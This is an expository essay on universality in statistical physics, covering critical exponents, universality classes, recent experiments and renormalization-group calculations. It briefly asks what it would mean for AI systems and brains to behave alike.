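# Universality in Physics and the Comparison of AI with Biological Agents

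## What does it mean for different microstructures to behave alike?

In physics, universality means that systems with different microscopic makeup share specified features of their large-scale behavior. The standard example comes from phase transitions. Water near a certain temperature and pressure follows the same mathematical law as a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetization, although water is a fluid of molecules and the magnet is a solid crystal. A small group of physicists worked out the theory of universality between 1963 and 1971. One of them, Leo Kadanoff, remarked in *Innovations in Statistical Physics* (2014) that scientists now use the phrase "universality classes" for many things besides phase transitions.

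Universality is a more serious possibility between brains and artificial neural networks, or between groups of people and groups of AI programs, than it is in pop music. Whether the term means anything in these cases depends on what it means for water and magnets.

### Water and a magnet

A phase is a form of matter with characteristic properties, such as liquid water or steam. A phase transition is the change from one phase to another as some control, usually temperature or pressure, varies. In a kettle this change is abrupt. Liquid and vapor exist side by side at the boiling point, and the liquid is more than a thousand times as dense. If temperature and pressure rise together in a strong sealed vessel so that both phases remain, the liquid expands and the vapor becomes denser, until their densities are equal at 647 kelvin (about 374 °C). This is water's critical point, and above that temperature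 no pressure will separate water into liquid and vapor. Carbon dioxide's critical point is at 304 kelvin (about 31 °C).

A magnet does something similar. Each of its atoms acts as a tiny magnet, called a spin. At low temperature the spins line up, giving the whole block a net magnetization. Heat disturbs the alignment, so as the temperature rises the magnetization falls, gently at first and then steeply, and reaches zero at the magnet's own critical temperature without a final jump. Physicists call such a transition continuous. The match with water holds for uniaxial magnets, whose spins can point only up or down along one axis of the crystal. Magnets whose spins can turn in any direction follow a slightly different law.

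To compare the two materials one needs a quantity that tracks the transition in each. An order parameter is a measurable quantity that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. For the magnet it is the magnetization, M. For water, Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, takes the difference between the density of the liquid and the density of the vapor, which he writes Ψ. Just below the critical temperature the magnet follows the rule

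M ~ (Tc − T)^β

Here T is the temperature and Tc is the critical temperature, so Tc − T is how far the temperature is below critical. The exponent β (beta) is a pure number. The sign ~ means "proportional to, and more exactly so the closer T comes to Tc", with a constant of proportionality that varies from material to material. A rule in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another is a power law, and β is a critical exponent, the power with which a quantity grows or vanishes as a system approaches its critical point. The same rule, with Ψ in place of M and the same β, describes water.

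That number is close to one third. If it were exactly one third, the magnetization would halve each time the gap Tc − T shrank eightfold. Physicists get a β of one half if they ignore fluctuations and assume each spin responds only to the average of the others, and the magnetization would then halve each time the gap shrank fourfold. With β at one third, the magnetization would halve whether the gap shrank from 0.8 of a degree to 0.1 or from 0.08 to 0.01, because a power law has no special distance from Tc at which the behavior changes.

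Lengths behave in the same way. Kadanoff describes a simplified fluid, the Ising model, that consists of boxes of high and low density, with forces that pull like toward like. At low temperature the boxes gather into a few huge regions. At high temperature they mix finely. At the critical temperature there are islands of every size, with smaller islands of the opposite kind inside them, and still smaller ones inside those. The same model serves for a uniaxial magnet if one reads "up" and "down" for high and low density. The correlation length, written ξ (xi), is roughly the typical size of these patches, or the distance over which what happens at one place goes along with what happens at another. It follows a power law of its own:

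ξ = a t^(−ν)

where t is the distance from the critical temperature as a dimensionless number, a is roughly the range of the microscopic forces, and ν (nu) is another critical exponent. Because of the minus sign, ξ grows without limit as t goes to zero. The forces themselves still reach only from one molecule to its near neighbors, and yet molecules very far apart come to vary together. In a real fluid one can see this happen: when the patches grow to about the wavelength of light, the clear liquid turns milky.

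Water and a uniaxial magnet share β, ν and the pattern of patches within patches, but little else. Their critical temperatures differ, and so do the constant multipliers in their power laws. The magnet attracts iron and water does not. Water molecules move around, while the magnet's spins stay at fixed places in the crystal.

### Universality classes and multiple realizability

Batterman quotes Kadanoff's 1971 hypothesis that all phase transitions fall into a small number of classes. A system's class depends on its dimensionality (a thin film counts as two-dimensional) and on the symmetry of its ordered state, which for a uniaxial magnet is the equivalence of up and down. Within a class, in Kadanoff's words, "only the names of the variables are changed." A universality class is the set of systems that share one large-scale limit and therefore the same critical exponents. In the renormalization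 group, the method that completed the theory, that limit corresponds to a fixed point.

Kadanoff also gave "alike" an exact sense. Take a model magnet in which each spin interacts only with its nearest neighbors. Now switch on a further interaction with the next-nearest neighbors, and let λ (lambda) be the ratio of the new strength to the old, so that moving λ from 0 to 1 changes the microscopic makeup by degrees. Write m₀(h, ε) for the magnetization at λ = 0, as a function of an external magnetic field h and of the relative distance from the critical temperature, ε = (T − Tc)/Tc. Universality is the claim that near the critical point, at any other λ in the range, the magnetization is

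M = a · m₀(bh, cε)

where a, b and c are numbers that depend on λ (this a has nothing to do with the length a above). The critical temperature shifts with λ as well. The function m₀ stays as it was. With no external field, m₀ is proportional to |ε|^β below the critical temperature, and so M is proportional to a·c^β·|ε|^β: the multiplier has changed and the exponent has not. One curve serves for every member of the class, provided one stretches the axes separately for each.

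The same approach applies to the change from nickel to iron, since λ can represent any gradual change in the interactions. Batterman therefore interprets universality as a stability result, in which large-scale behavior can stay the same when small-scale details change. But if spins that could only point up or down become free to point in any direction, the symmetry changes and the magnet belongs to a different universality class.

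Philosophers have an older, related notion called multiple realizability, the possibility that different lower-level structures produce the same higher-level property or behavior. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might correspond to one type of physical state in a human and another in a Martian or a robot capable of pain. Endicott's *Multiple Realizability* points out that the idea is commonplace among computer scientists; Alan Turing, for example, considered a machine's specific physical properties unimportant for a theory of computation. Franklin's (2020) *Can Multiple Realisation be Explained?* applies the notion beyond minds, using electrical conductivity as its example.

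A universality class whose members differ in makeup is a case of multiple realizability, but multiple realizability doesn't imply universality. The philosopher James Woodward illustrates this in *Batter (Man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023) with a science-fiction example. Suppose the generalizations of everyday psychology, about how beliefs and desires lead to action, hold in a human brain only when its wiring and neurotransmitter levels are in one very special condition, and break down after any small disturbance. Suppose they also hold in silicon-based Martian brains, again only in one very special condition. Two substrates then produce the same psychology, which is literally multiple realizability. But the behavior is fragile in both, and the example includes no smooth path of working cases between the human brain and the Martian one. Woodward doubts that physicists would call this universality.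 It could hardly meet Kadanoff's definition, because there is no λ along which anything stays fixed.

Woodward also distinguishes two kinds of insensitivity that tend to go by one name. The first is insensitivity to changes that physically occur within a system. A gas, for example, keeps obeying the gas laws while its molecules constantly change velocity. The second is insensitivity to the differences between systems, such as a gas and a ferromagnet. No physical process turns one into the other, and the transformation that links them is purely mathematical. Woodward's impression is that physicists mostly reserve "universality" for the second kind, while often assuming that each system is also stable against its own internal changes. The two kinds are easy to confuse when thinking about brains. Neurons fire erratically, some die, and new connections form all the time, yet a person's thinking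 stays much the same. This is good evidence that thinking is insensitive to the changes brains ordinarily undergo, but it isn't evidence about what would happen in silicon.

### Two why-questions

Batterman introduces universality with rainbows. Every rainbow has the same pattern of spacings and intensities, although the raindrops differ in size and shape from one shower to the next. An explanation of why a particular rainbow has the spacings it has may need to mention the drops in that shower. Batterman holds that such an explanation arguably doesn't tell us why the spacings are the same in showers with different drops, even if we had one for every rainbow.

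Even if somebody had explained every rainbow, the explanations would not show which facts about the drops could have been different without changing the bow. A careful reader of all the explanations might notice that certain details never affected the result. But that reader would be comparing the explanations, which no single one of them does, and would already have started on the question about the pattern. The physicist Michael Fisher, whom Batterman quotes, made the point about critical exponents. Suppose a computer were large enough to solve the basic equation of quantum mechanics for a whole material, and it gave the right answer. In Fisher's view, we would still not understand why the exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry.

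The same gap exists in accounts of the mind. Some philosophers who want to reduce the mental to the physical do so one species at a time, so that pain is the firing of C-fibers in humans and of some other fiber in octopuses. Franklin and Robertson (2022), in a review of Batterman's book *A Middle Way*, report his objection that this leaves unexplained what the pains of different creatures have in common. They agree that the question is important but disagree with him about the answer, which they expect physicists can eventually build up from the lower level.

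### Alike in what, over what range, and how closely

Whether two systems behave alike depends on which quantity is compared. Water and carbon dioxide have the same exponent β, but their critical temperatures are more than 300 kelvin apart. The choice of quantity also matters well away from critical points. Woodward's example is the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of ordinary fluids. The equations have the same form for fluids of very different molecular composition, but the viscosity, which has to be supplied separately, differs between water and oil. Robertson's *Autonomy generalised* (2021) allows for such cases in its account of when a higher-level description can do without the lower level. The independence can be partial, with some of the details mattering and others not. Even at the critical point, systems with the same β can differ in other ways. A fluid and a uniaxial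 magnet both respond more and more slowly as they approach it, but the exponents that govern the slowing differ.

According to Woodward, Lawrence Shapiro and Thomas Polger, who doubt that multiple realizability is common, in effect require two systems to agree in every quantity before they count as alike. He takes up their discussion of well-known experiments in which researchers destroyed the normal input to ferrets' hearing pathway, so that signals from the eyes also reached the auditory cortex. The ferrets could see with it, but they did worse than normal ferrets on some fine-grained visual tasks, though not on others. Shapiro and Polger infer from this shortfall that the rewired and normal brains do not realize the same property. Woodward replies that sameness is always relative to particular effects, and that by their standard the differences between water and oil would refute the universality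 of the Navier–Stokes equations. He seems to be right, because two systems that really differ will nearly always differ in some effect, and requiring total agreement would therefore leave almost no cases of universality.

A claim that two systems behave alike must also specify the conditions under which they do. The power law for M holds close to the critical temperature Tc but fails farther away, and a glass of water and a magnet at room temperature share no such law. Woodward's imaginary brains are an extreme case because they agree only when each brain is in one exact condition, and not in nearby conditions.

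Whether systems count as behaving alike also depends on the precision of the comparison. Batterman (2017), in *Autonomy of Theories*, describes the puzzle as one about "identical or nearly identical behavior", which leaves open how close "nearly" has to be. His table of exponents, based on data from 1971, gives β as 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon and 0.359 for superfluid helium, and he places them all in one class "within experimental error". Later and far more exact calculations give about 0.326 for the class of ordinary fluids and 0.349 for that of helium, whose order parameter has a different symmetry, so at today's precision ordinary fluids and helium don't behave alike.

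There must also have been some reason to think the microscopic difference would matter. Newton's law of gravity applies equally to red and blue masses, but nobody calls that universality because, as Woodward notes, no physical theory ever suggested that color might affect gravitation. The difference between fluids and ferromagnets meets this condition because several well-founded theories treat them as very different things.

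The same questions arise when comparing AI with biological agents. Brains and artificial neural networks differ in substrate, in ways we might expect to matter, and saying that they "behave alike" could mean that they have similar error rates on a recognition task, have similar internal signals, or act similarly when a goal conflicts with an instruction. Agreement in one of these respects doesn't establish agreement in the others, just as carbon dioxide's exponent doesn't determine its critical temperature. It also matters how far the agreement extends beyond tested situations, and how large a discrepancy still counts as agreement. Even if a brain and a network agree in some specific respect, full accounts of both might still not explain why they agree. Without that explanation, there is little reason to expect a network with a different design to agree as well.

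## How closely do physically different systems agree at a critical point?

One of the best-known demonstrations of universality is older than the theory. In 1945 the British chemist E. A. Guggenheim published *The Principle of Corresponding States*, in which he compared the liquid-vapor curves of eight simple fluids: neon, argon, krypton, xenon, nitrogen, oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane. Their critical temperatures run from 44 kelvin for neon to 290 kelvin for xenon. Guggenheim divided each temperature by the fluid's own critical temperature and each density by its own critical density, then plotted the results together. The eight curves very nearly coincided, and one formula described the gap between the liquid density ρl and the vapor density ρv in all of them:

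(ρl − ρv)/ρc = 3.5 (1 − T/Tc)^(1/3)

Here ρc is the density at the critical point. At 10% below the critical temperature (136 kelvin for argon and 261 kelvin for xenon), the gap is about 1.6ρc.

The exponent of one third was a good guess, though not quite right. When a fluid moves a hundred times closer to its critical temperature, an exponent of one third predicts that the gap shrinks by a factor of 4.6, while the modern value of 0.326 predicts a factor of 4.5. Guggenheim could hardly have detected the difference in his data.

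His eight fluids are also rather similar. Their molecules are small and attract one another weakly, through forces of nearly the same form. When forces differ only in strength and range, rescaling should make the curves coincide both near the critical point and far from it. This principle of corresponding states, which gives Guggenheim's paper its title, is narrower than universality. Water doesn't follow it, because hydrogen bonds hold its molecules together much more strongly. The multiplier is near 4 in standard engineering formulas for water, compared with 3.5 in Guggenheim's formula. But close to the critical point, water has the same exponent as xenon.

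Little besides the exponent carries over from xenon to water. Xenon reaches its critical point at 290 kelvin, roughly room temperature, and 58 times atmospheric pressure. Water reaches its critical point at 647 kelvin and nearly 220 times atmospheric pressure. Guggenheim's formula doesn't predict these numbers, and someone has to measure Tc and ρc for each fluid before using it.

### Three classes in three dimensions

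Three universality classes cover many of the continuous transitions in ordinary three-dimensional materials, and they differ in the kind of order parameter they have. In the Ising class, it is a single number, positive or negative, as in a uniaxial magnet or a fluid. In the XY class, it is an arrow that can turn within a plane. Superfluid helium belongs to this class because its order parameter is a quantum wave with a size and an angle (its phase). In the Heisenberg class, the arrow can point in any direction in space, as spins do in some magnets.

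Theorists compute the exponents by simulating simple lattice models and, more recently, by the conformal bootstrap, which narrows down the possible values using the requirement that a theory's symmetries be mutually consistent. The measurements in the table are of ν, the correlation-length exponent. Lunacek and Cannell measured it in carbon dioxide in 1971 by scattering light, and Belanger and Yoshizawa measured it in iron difluoride, a uniaxial magnet, in 1987 with neutrons. Als-Nielsen, Dietrich and Passell measured it in two europium compounds in 1976, also with neutrons. The helium value follows from an experiment in orbit, described below.

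| Class | Computed β | Computed ν | Measured ν in a fluid | Measured ν in a magnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising | 0.326 | 0.630 | 0.63 ± 0.01 (carbon dioxide) | 0.64 ± 0.01 (iron difluoride) |
| XY | 0.349 | 0.672 | 0.671 (superfluid helium) | – |
| Heisenberg | 0.369 | 0.712 | – | 0.68 ± 0.02 (europium oxide), 0.70 ± 0.02 (europium sulfide) |

The first row compares a fluid with a magnet. Carbon dioxide and iron difluoride agree with each other and with the computed value to within the errors, and iron difluoride is about three error bars from the XY value. The europium results agree less closely. Europium oxide's 0.68 is nearer to the XY value than to the Heisenberg one, so physicists could not have classified it correctly from this measurement alone. They place it in the Heisenberg class because its crystal gives the spins almost no preferred direction.

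Classes differ in dimension as well as symmetry. In two dimensions the Ising class has a β of exactly 1/8 instead of 0.326, and crystals whose magnetic atoms lie in well-separated layers, such as potassium cobalt fluoride, give about 0.12. The range of the interaction matters too. In a three-dimensional Ising system, an interaction that falls off faster than about the fifth power of distance leaves the exponents in the table unchanged. An interaction that falls off more slowly than the 4.5th power gives β = 1/2, the value from theories that ignore fluctuations. Between these two limits, the exponents shift gradually. The attraction between xenon atoms falls off as the sixth power, so it counts as short-range. The renormalization group explains why only these few features matter.

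### The helium mismatch

Superfluid helium provides the most precise test, and theory and experiment disagree slightly. At about 2.17 kelvin liquid helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without viscosity. Near that temperature its specific heat (the heat needed to warm it by one degree) contains a term proportional to |t|^(−α), where t is again the relative distance from the transition and α is another critical exponent. For helium α is negative and very close to zero, which makes it hard to measure precisely. Moving a million times closer to the transition reduces the term by 16 percent if α is −0.0127 and by 19 percent if it is −0.0151, so experimenters have to take measurements extremely close to the transition to distinguish such values.

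Gravity prevents this on the ground. The liquid's weight raises the pressure at the bottom of the container, and since the transition temperature depends on pressure, the sample doesn't change all at once. According to *Theory and Satellite Experiment for Critical Exponent alpha of lambda-Transition*, this smeared the peak over about a millionth of a degree in an earlier experiment, which gave α = −0.026 ± 0.004. Even for a single spot in the liquid, *Renormalization-group calculation of the superfluid/normal-fluid interface of liquid 4He in gravity* (2011) puts the limit at about 25 billionths of a degree from the transition. So in October 1992 a team flew helium aboard the space shuttle Columbia. Lipa, Nissen and colleagues (2003), in *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity very near the Lambda Point*, report measurements to within 2 billionths of a degree and a final value of

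α = −0.0127 ± 0.0003

Campostrini, Hasenbusch and colleagues (2006), in *The critical exponents of the superfluid transition in 4He*, computed α = −0.0151 ± 0.0003 for the XY class. They simulated two lattice models designed to converge quickly, on lattices of up to 128 sites a side, and combined the results with long series expansions. They noted that their value disagrees with the measured one. The gap of 0.0024 is nearly six times the combined uncertainty, and newer work has not closed it. In 2020 Chester and colleagues used the conformal bootstrap, a quite different method, and found ν to be about 0.6718. Since 3ν = 2 − α, this gives an α of roughly −0.0152.

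The computed value looks secure because two independent methods agree on it, and the experimental error bar is probably too small. An earlier analysis of the same flight gave −0.01056 ± 0.00038. The revision moved the result by 0.0021, more than five times the earlier error bar and almost as much as the remaining difference between experiment and computation. But nobody has shown where the error lies, and the measurement doesn't appear to have been repeated in orbit.

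The mismatch doesn't cast much doubt on helium's class. Expressed as ν, the two values are 0.6709 and 0.6717, which differ by about a tenth of a percent. The Ising and Heisenberg classes are much further away, with α of about 0.11 and −0.13. Lipa and colleagues checked a second prediction. The multiplier in the specific-heat law varies from one material to another, but the ratio of its value above the transition to its value below should be the same throughout a class. They found a ratio of 1.053 ± 0.002, which agrees well with theory, whereas the ratio in the Ising class is only about 0.53.

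### Growing surfaces and fluids of light

Some universality classes contain systems that never reach equilibrium and have no critical temperature to tune to. The main example is named after Kardar, Parisi and Zhang (KPZ), who in 1986 wrote down an equation for the height h of a growing surface:

∂h/∂t = K∇²h + (G/2)(∇h)² + noise

In this equation t is time. The first term, with strength K, smooths out bumps. The second, with strength G, makes the surface grow at right angles to itself wherever it slopes. The noise represents the random arrival of material. The surface's roughness grows as a power of time, then levels off at a value proportional to a power of the surface's size. That second power is called the roughness exponent. For a surface grown on a line, it is exactly 1/2. Nobody has an exact value for a surface grown on a plane, but Lapas, Gomes-Filho and Oliveira (2026), in *Chasing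 the KPZ exponents*, cite 0.3869 ± 0.0004 from simulations. They also cite thin films of several materials whose growth fits the two-dimensional class.

A much stranger candidate for the class is a condensate of polaritons, particles that are part light and part electronic excitation in a semiconductor. A laser keeps creating polaritons while others leak away, and when there are enough of them, they share a single quantum wave. The condensate has no surface, and Physics Today noted that these condensates bear little resemblance to other KPZ systems. In theory, the wave's phase, which is how far along in its cycle it is at each point, obeys the same equation as the height. If so, the logarithm of the light's coherence should fall as distance to the power 0.78 and as time to the power 0.48. Coherence measures how well light from two places or two moments interferes.

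In *Observation of Kardar-Parisi-Zhang universal scaling in two dimensions* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Widmann, Dam and colleagues tested whether the exponents depend on the shape of the lattice, which they shouldn't if they are universal. They etched tiny light-trapping resonators into a semiconductor, some in a square lattice and some in a triangular one, lit them with a flat circular laser spot and measured the coherence with an interferometer. Lapas and colleagues accept the results, which they quote as exponents of 0.42 ± 0.03 for the square lattice and 0.39 ± 0.03 for the triangular one.

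In July 2026, Bloch, Escalera and colleagues disputed the agreement with KPZ scaling in *Comment on "Observation of Kardar–Parisi–Zhang universal scaling in two dimensions"*. They reanalyzed the same data and found that the logarithm of the coherence falls in proportion to time and to the square of distance, which are not the KPZ powers. On the square lattice, the KPZ curves left residual errors two to three times as large as the simpler curves with these powers. They attributed the apparent agreement to a missing normalization. Stray light from uncondensed polaritons distorts the signal at very short distances, so one has to correct the overall level before comparing the data with the predicted curve. When they generated artificial data with no KPZ behavior and chose the wrong level, the result looked much like a KPZ curve.

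Less than two weeks later, all seven critics and four colleagues put out their own claim to have seen the two-dimensional KPZ class. Fontaine, Helluin and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing over universal scaling laws in two-dimensional driven dissipative condensates*, used a flat cavity without a lattice and report exponents that match the KPZ values of 0.24 for growth in time and 0.39 for roughness. When they changed the cavity to make the polaritons more like light, the coherence followed a different law, which they assign to the Edwards–Wilkinson class, where the KPZ equation's second term has no noticeable effect. The test is careful because it shows both classes in one apparatus. But the measurements cover times only from about 2 to 40 trillionths of a second, and distances from about 6 micrometers to somewhat less than the 60-micrometer width of the laser spot. These ranges are short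 for establishing a power law, and much shorter than the range in the helium experiment, so the case for placing polaritons in the two-dimensional KPZ class is promising but not settled.

### Energy levels in a chain of atoms

A universality class fixes a system's critical exponents, and at a critical point in a one-dimensional quantum system it should also fix the ratios between the lowest energy levels. Theorists have been able to calculate these ratios for about forty years. Sun, Le and colleagues (2026) measured such ratios directly in *Experimental observation of conformal field theory spectra*. SciTechDaily reports that the paper appeared in *Nature* in August 2026 and that the experiment used strontium atoms.

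The researchers held between 7 and 35 atoms in a line with focused laser beams. Other lasers could excite each atom to a high-energy state, but an excited atom prevents its neighbors from being excited. Depending on the frequency of these lasers, the chain either has no pattern or settles into one in which every other atom is excited. The critical point between these two phases belongs to the Ising class, in its two-dimensional form because time counts as a second dimension. The researchers brought the chain to this point, varied the lasers periodically and recorded the frequencies at which the chain responded, each of which corresponds to an energy level.

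Theory predicts energy levels in the ratio 2:4:6:8 for states that are symmetric under swapping the two ends of the chain, and 3:5:7 for the others. The measurements fit both. The energies should also be inversely proportional to the chain's length, and for the longer chains they were. The 7-atom chain deviated from this scaling because its levels lie too high in energy for the universal theory to apply. The chain stayed in the Ising class with a different interaction between next-nearest neighbors, and its second level was 2.08 ± 0.04 times the first, compared with a predicted 2.

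The results are less decisive at the tricritical point, where the continuous transition becomes abrupt and a different class takes over. The predicted ratio of the first two levels there depends on how one treats the ends of the chain. With free ends the team measured 1.45 ± 0.25 against a prediction of 4/3, and with fixed ends 1.98 ± 0.06 against 2. An intermediate setting gave 2.5 ± 0.4, about two error bars below the predicted 10/3, which Sun and colleagues attribute mainly to uncertainty about the strength of the interaction between next-nearest neighbors. They had located the tricritical point and the intermediate setting by searching in simulations for the conditions where the ratios came closest to theory, so the tricritical measurements check the simulations at least as much as they independently identify the class.

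### A gas of light

The third experiment used a gas of photons. Photons are bosons, the type of particle that can share a single quantum state. When a gas of bosons is cold or dense enough, it forms a Bose–Einstein condensate, with a large fraction of the particles in the lowest state. Atoms in a gas always interact a little, which puts atomic condensates in the XY class. Einstein's original prediction was for particles that don't interact, and theorists expect such a gas to behave differently. Photons come very close to this ideal. Kleebank, Vewinger and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of critical scaling in the Bose gas universality class*, trapped photons between two mirrors about 1.6 micrometers apart, in a dye whose molecules repeatedly absorbed and re-emitted them until they reached the dye's temperature of 300 kelvin. One mirror had a square box about 40 to 80 micrometers wide printed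 into its surface. The team added photons to approach condensation and worked out the correlation length from the angles at which light escaped. The correlation length grew with an exponent of ν = 0.52 ± 0.04, where their theory predicts about 1/2 with a slowly varying correction.

The University of Bonn's press release, *Light gases exhibit critical behavior* (idw, 2026), calls this the first experiment to demonstrate that photon gases form a distinct universality class. The paper claims a first test of the predictions for such a class, which is closer to what a single exponent can support. The measured ν is well away from the XY value of 0.67, but ignoring fluctuations also gives 1/2 for many systems, so ν alone cannot identify the new class. It is also unclear whether there is only one new class. *Non-classical critical exponents at ideal Bose-Einstein condensation* (2018) derives ν =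 1 for a noninteracting gas in three dimensions and argues that the accepted classification was wrong. *Universal critical behavior in ideal Bose-Einstein condensation* (2026) finds three classes, and which one applies depends on how many low-energy states are available, which the shape of the trap can change.

Kleebank and colleagues put the interaction strength between their photons at about a millionth, orders of magnitude below the values for atomic gases in the same units. Even weak interactions change the fluctuations near the critical point enough to move a gas into the XY class. Two gases that look almost identical under ordinary conditions can therefore have different critical exponents, even though carbon dioxide and a magnet have the same ones.

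## How does the renormalization group explain the agreement?

The renormalization group is a method that repeatedly coarse-grains and rescales a model and tracks how its parameters change. Coarse-graining replaces a model's detailed description with one that keeps fewer, larger-scale variables. Most differences between carbon dioxide and a uniaxial magnet shrink with each repetition. A few kinds of difference grow, including the weak interactions that distinguish an ordinary gas of atoms from an ideal gas. There is a small example from probability theory in which one can follow every step exactly.

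### The central limit theorem in ten steps

According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities approaches a normal distribution (the bell curve, also called a Gaussian) once it is suitably shifted and scaled. The original distribution hardly matters, as long as its variance is finite. Jona-Lasinio (2010), in *Analogies in theoretical physics*, derives the theorem as a renormalization calculation. Take two independent copies of a random quantity X, add them and divide by √2:

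X′ = (X₁ + X₂)/√2

We then do the same to X′, and so on. The addition is the coarse-graining, since one number replaces two, and the division is the rescaling. After ten steps, each number stands for 1,024 original ones.

The effect is easiest to see in the cumulants, numbers that describe a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth compares the weight of the tails with that of a bell curve. In a normal distribution, the third and all higher cumulants are zero. Adding two independent copies of a variable doubles each cumulant, and dividing the sum by √2 then divides the nth cumulant by 2^(n/2). One step therefore multiplies the nth cumulant by 2^(1−n/2).

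| Cumulant | Factor per step | Factor after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| First (mean) | 1.41 | 32 |
| Second (variance) | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.71 | 1/32 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 1/1,024 |
| Sixth | 0.25 | about one millionth |

Suppose one quantity is the toss of a coin, scored +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and another is the wait for a radioactive atom to decay, measured in units of the average wait, minus 1. Both have mean zero and variance 1, but the coin has only two possible values, while the wait has a continuous range and a long tail on one side. The third and fourth cumulants are 0 and −2 for the coin, and 2 and 6 for the wait. After ten steps, they are 0 and −0.002 for the coin, and 0.06 and 0.006 for the wait, and the two distributions are nearly the same bell curve.

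The mean, by contrast, grows with each step. If the coin is slightly biased, with a mean of 0.1, the mean after ten steps is 3.2, more than three times the standard deviation. The distribution approaches a bell curve centered on zero only if its mean starts at exactly zero. The variance stays the same, so each variance has its own limit. In renormalization group terms, the mean is a relevant parameter, the variance is marginal, and the higher cumulants are irrelevant. Each bell curve centered on zero is a fixed point, because the step leaves it unchanged.

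If the variance is infinite, this reasoning fails. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but has far heavier tails, with the chance of a value larger than x falling only as 1/x. The sum of two Cauchy quantities has the same distribution as twice one of them. Dividing by √2 therefore leaves a distribution √2 times too wide, and after ten steps it is 32 times too wide. Dividing by 2 instead leaves it unchanged. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010) show in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* that changing the rescaling gives a family of fixed points, the Lévy stable laws, and they study which distributions each of them attracts. If the chance of a value larger than x falls as x^(−μ), with μ below 2, the right divisor is 2^(1/μ). So which limit applies can depend on the far tail of a distribution, which a modest sample might never reveal.

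The limit also depends on what the coarse-graining keeps. In *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem*, Amir (2019) applies nearly the same procedure to sums and to the largest of many values. The largest value has three possible limiting distributions, none of which is the bell curve.

### Blocks of spins

The spins in a magnet are correlated. Well above the critical temperature this makes little difference, because each spin varies together with only a few others nearby. At the critical temperature, the correlations extend across the whole magnet. In the two-dimensional Ising model, each spin counts as +1 or −1. If the spins in a block of 100 by 100 were independent, their sum would typically be about 100 in size, but at the critical point it is about 5,000. Jona-Lasinio attributes the failure of the square-root rule to the correlations, whose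 contribution to the variance of the sum diverges at the critical point. In a model with a simple hierarchy of blocks, *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) reports that the critical block sums no longer follow a bell curve.

Kadanoff found a way to deal with such correlations at Christmas 1965. He covered the two-dimensional Ising model with blocks of three by three spins and gave each block a single direction, that of the majority. He then assumed that the blocks themselves behave like an Ising model, slightly farther from its critical point. If the blocks are b spins wide, the distance from the critical temperature changes to

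t′ = b^y t

where y is an unknown number. In units of the new spacing, the correlation length ξ is b times shorter than before. The rule ξ ~ t^(−ν) can hold for both descriptions only if ν = 1/y. Kadanoff could relate all the critical exponents to y and one similar number for pressure (or, in a magnet, for the magnetic field), but for six years neither he nor anyone else could calculate the two numbers.

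His assumption isn't quite true, because the blocks interact in ways that the original spins did not. Course notes from MIT illustrate this with a simpler kind of coarse-graining, in which one removes every second spin of a square lattice, like the black squares of a chessboard. Let K be the strength of the interaction between neighbors divided by the temperature, so that a pair of aligned neighbors contributes a factor e^K to the probability of a configuration, and an opposed pair e^(−K). Averaging over the two directions of a removed spin leaves its four neighbors s₁ to s₄ with a joint factor of

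2 cosh[K(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)]

Reproducing this factor requires an interaction between every pair of the four spins, including diagonal pairs, and an interaction that depends on the product of all four. At the critical temperature of the square lattice, K is 0.441. After one step, the coupling between new neighbors is 0.27, the diagonal coupling is 0.14 and the four-spin coupling is −0.04. The next step produces more kinds of interaction.

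In 1971 Kenneth Wilson completed the theory by following all the interactions at once. Delamotte (2008), in *An introduction to the nonperturbative renormalization group*, describes a model as a point in a space with one axis for every possible coupling. A renormalization step moves the point. If **K** stands for the whole list of couplings, the step is a function R:

**K**′ = R(**K**)

Carrying out the step exactly would preserve the model's thermodynamics and long-distance behavior, but it would be as hard as solving the model outright. The method is useful because one can approximate the short-distance part crudely and still learn a good deal from where the point goes.

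A fixed point is a model **K*** for which R(**K***) = **K***. Each step divides the correlation length by b but leaves a fixed point unchanged, so the correlation length there must be zero or infinite. It is zero for complete order or complete disorder, and infinite at a critical point.

### The triangular lattice

Niemeijer and van Leeuwen did one of the first calculations of this kind in the early 1970s. They took the Ising model on a triangular lattice, in which each spin has six neighbors, and divided it into triangular cells of three spins. The cells also form a triangular lattice, with a spacing √3 times the original, so b = √3. Each cell takes the direction of the majority of its spins. The simplest version keeps only the coupling K between neighbors and drops the other interactions that the step creates.

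A cell whose majority points up has four possible arrangements. In one of them all three spins point up, and the three aligned pairs give it a weight of e^(3K). In each of the other three, one spin points down, and one aligned pair and two opposed pairs give a weight of e^(−K). Averaging a single spin over these four arrangements gives

f = (e^(3K) + e^(−K)) / (e^(3K) + 3e^(−K))

Two bonds join each pair of neighboring cells. To first order, one replaces the spin at each end of a bond by its average, which is f times the direction of its cell. The coupling between cells is then

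K′ = 2K f²

When K is small, f is close to 1/2 and K′ is about half of K. When K is large, f is close to 1 and K′ is almost twice K. K′ equals K at one value in between, K*, where f² = 1/2. Solving for K* gives e^(4K*) = 1 + 2√2, or K* ≈ 0.336.

If the coupling starts at 0.30, just below the fixed point, successive steps reduce it to 0.28, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.17, and it keeps falling toward zero. On a large enough scale, the cells hardly influence one another, and the magnet is disordered. If the coupling starts at 0.37, just above the fixed point, the steps raise it to 0.39, 0.44, 0.52 and 0.69. The cells then align one another more and more strongly, as in a magnet below its critical temperature.

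The critical exponent comes from how fast K moves away from K*. For small deviations the step is nearly linear, and each repetition multiplies the deviation K − K* by the same factor λ, which is the slope of K′ against K at the fixed point. Here λ ≈ 1.62. The deviation is proportional to t, so t grows by a factor of λ while the correlation length shrinks by a factor of b. Putting both into ξ ~ t^(−ν) gives λ^ν = b, and so

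ν = ln b / ln λ

With b = √3 and λ = 1.62, this gives ν ≈ 1.13. The exact value for the two-dimensional Ising model is 1, while theories that ignore fluctuations give 1/2.

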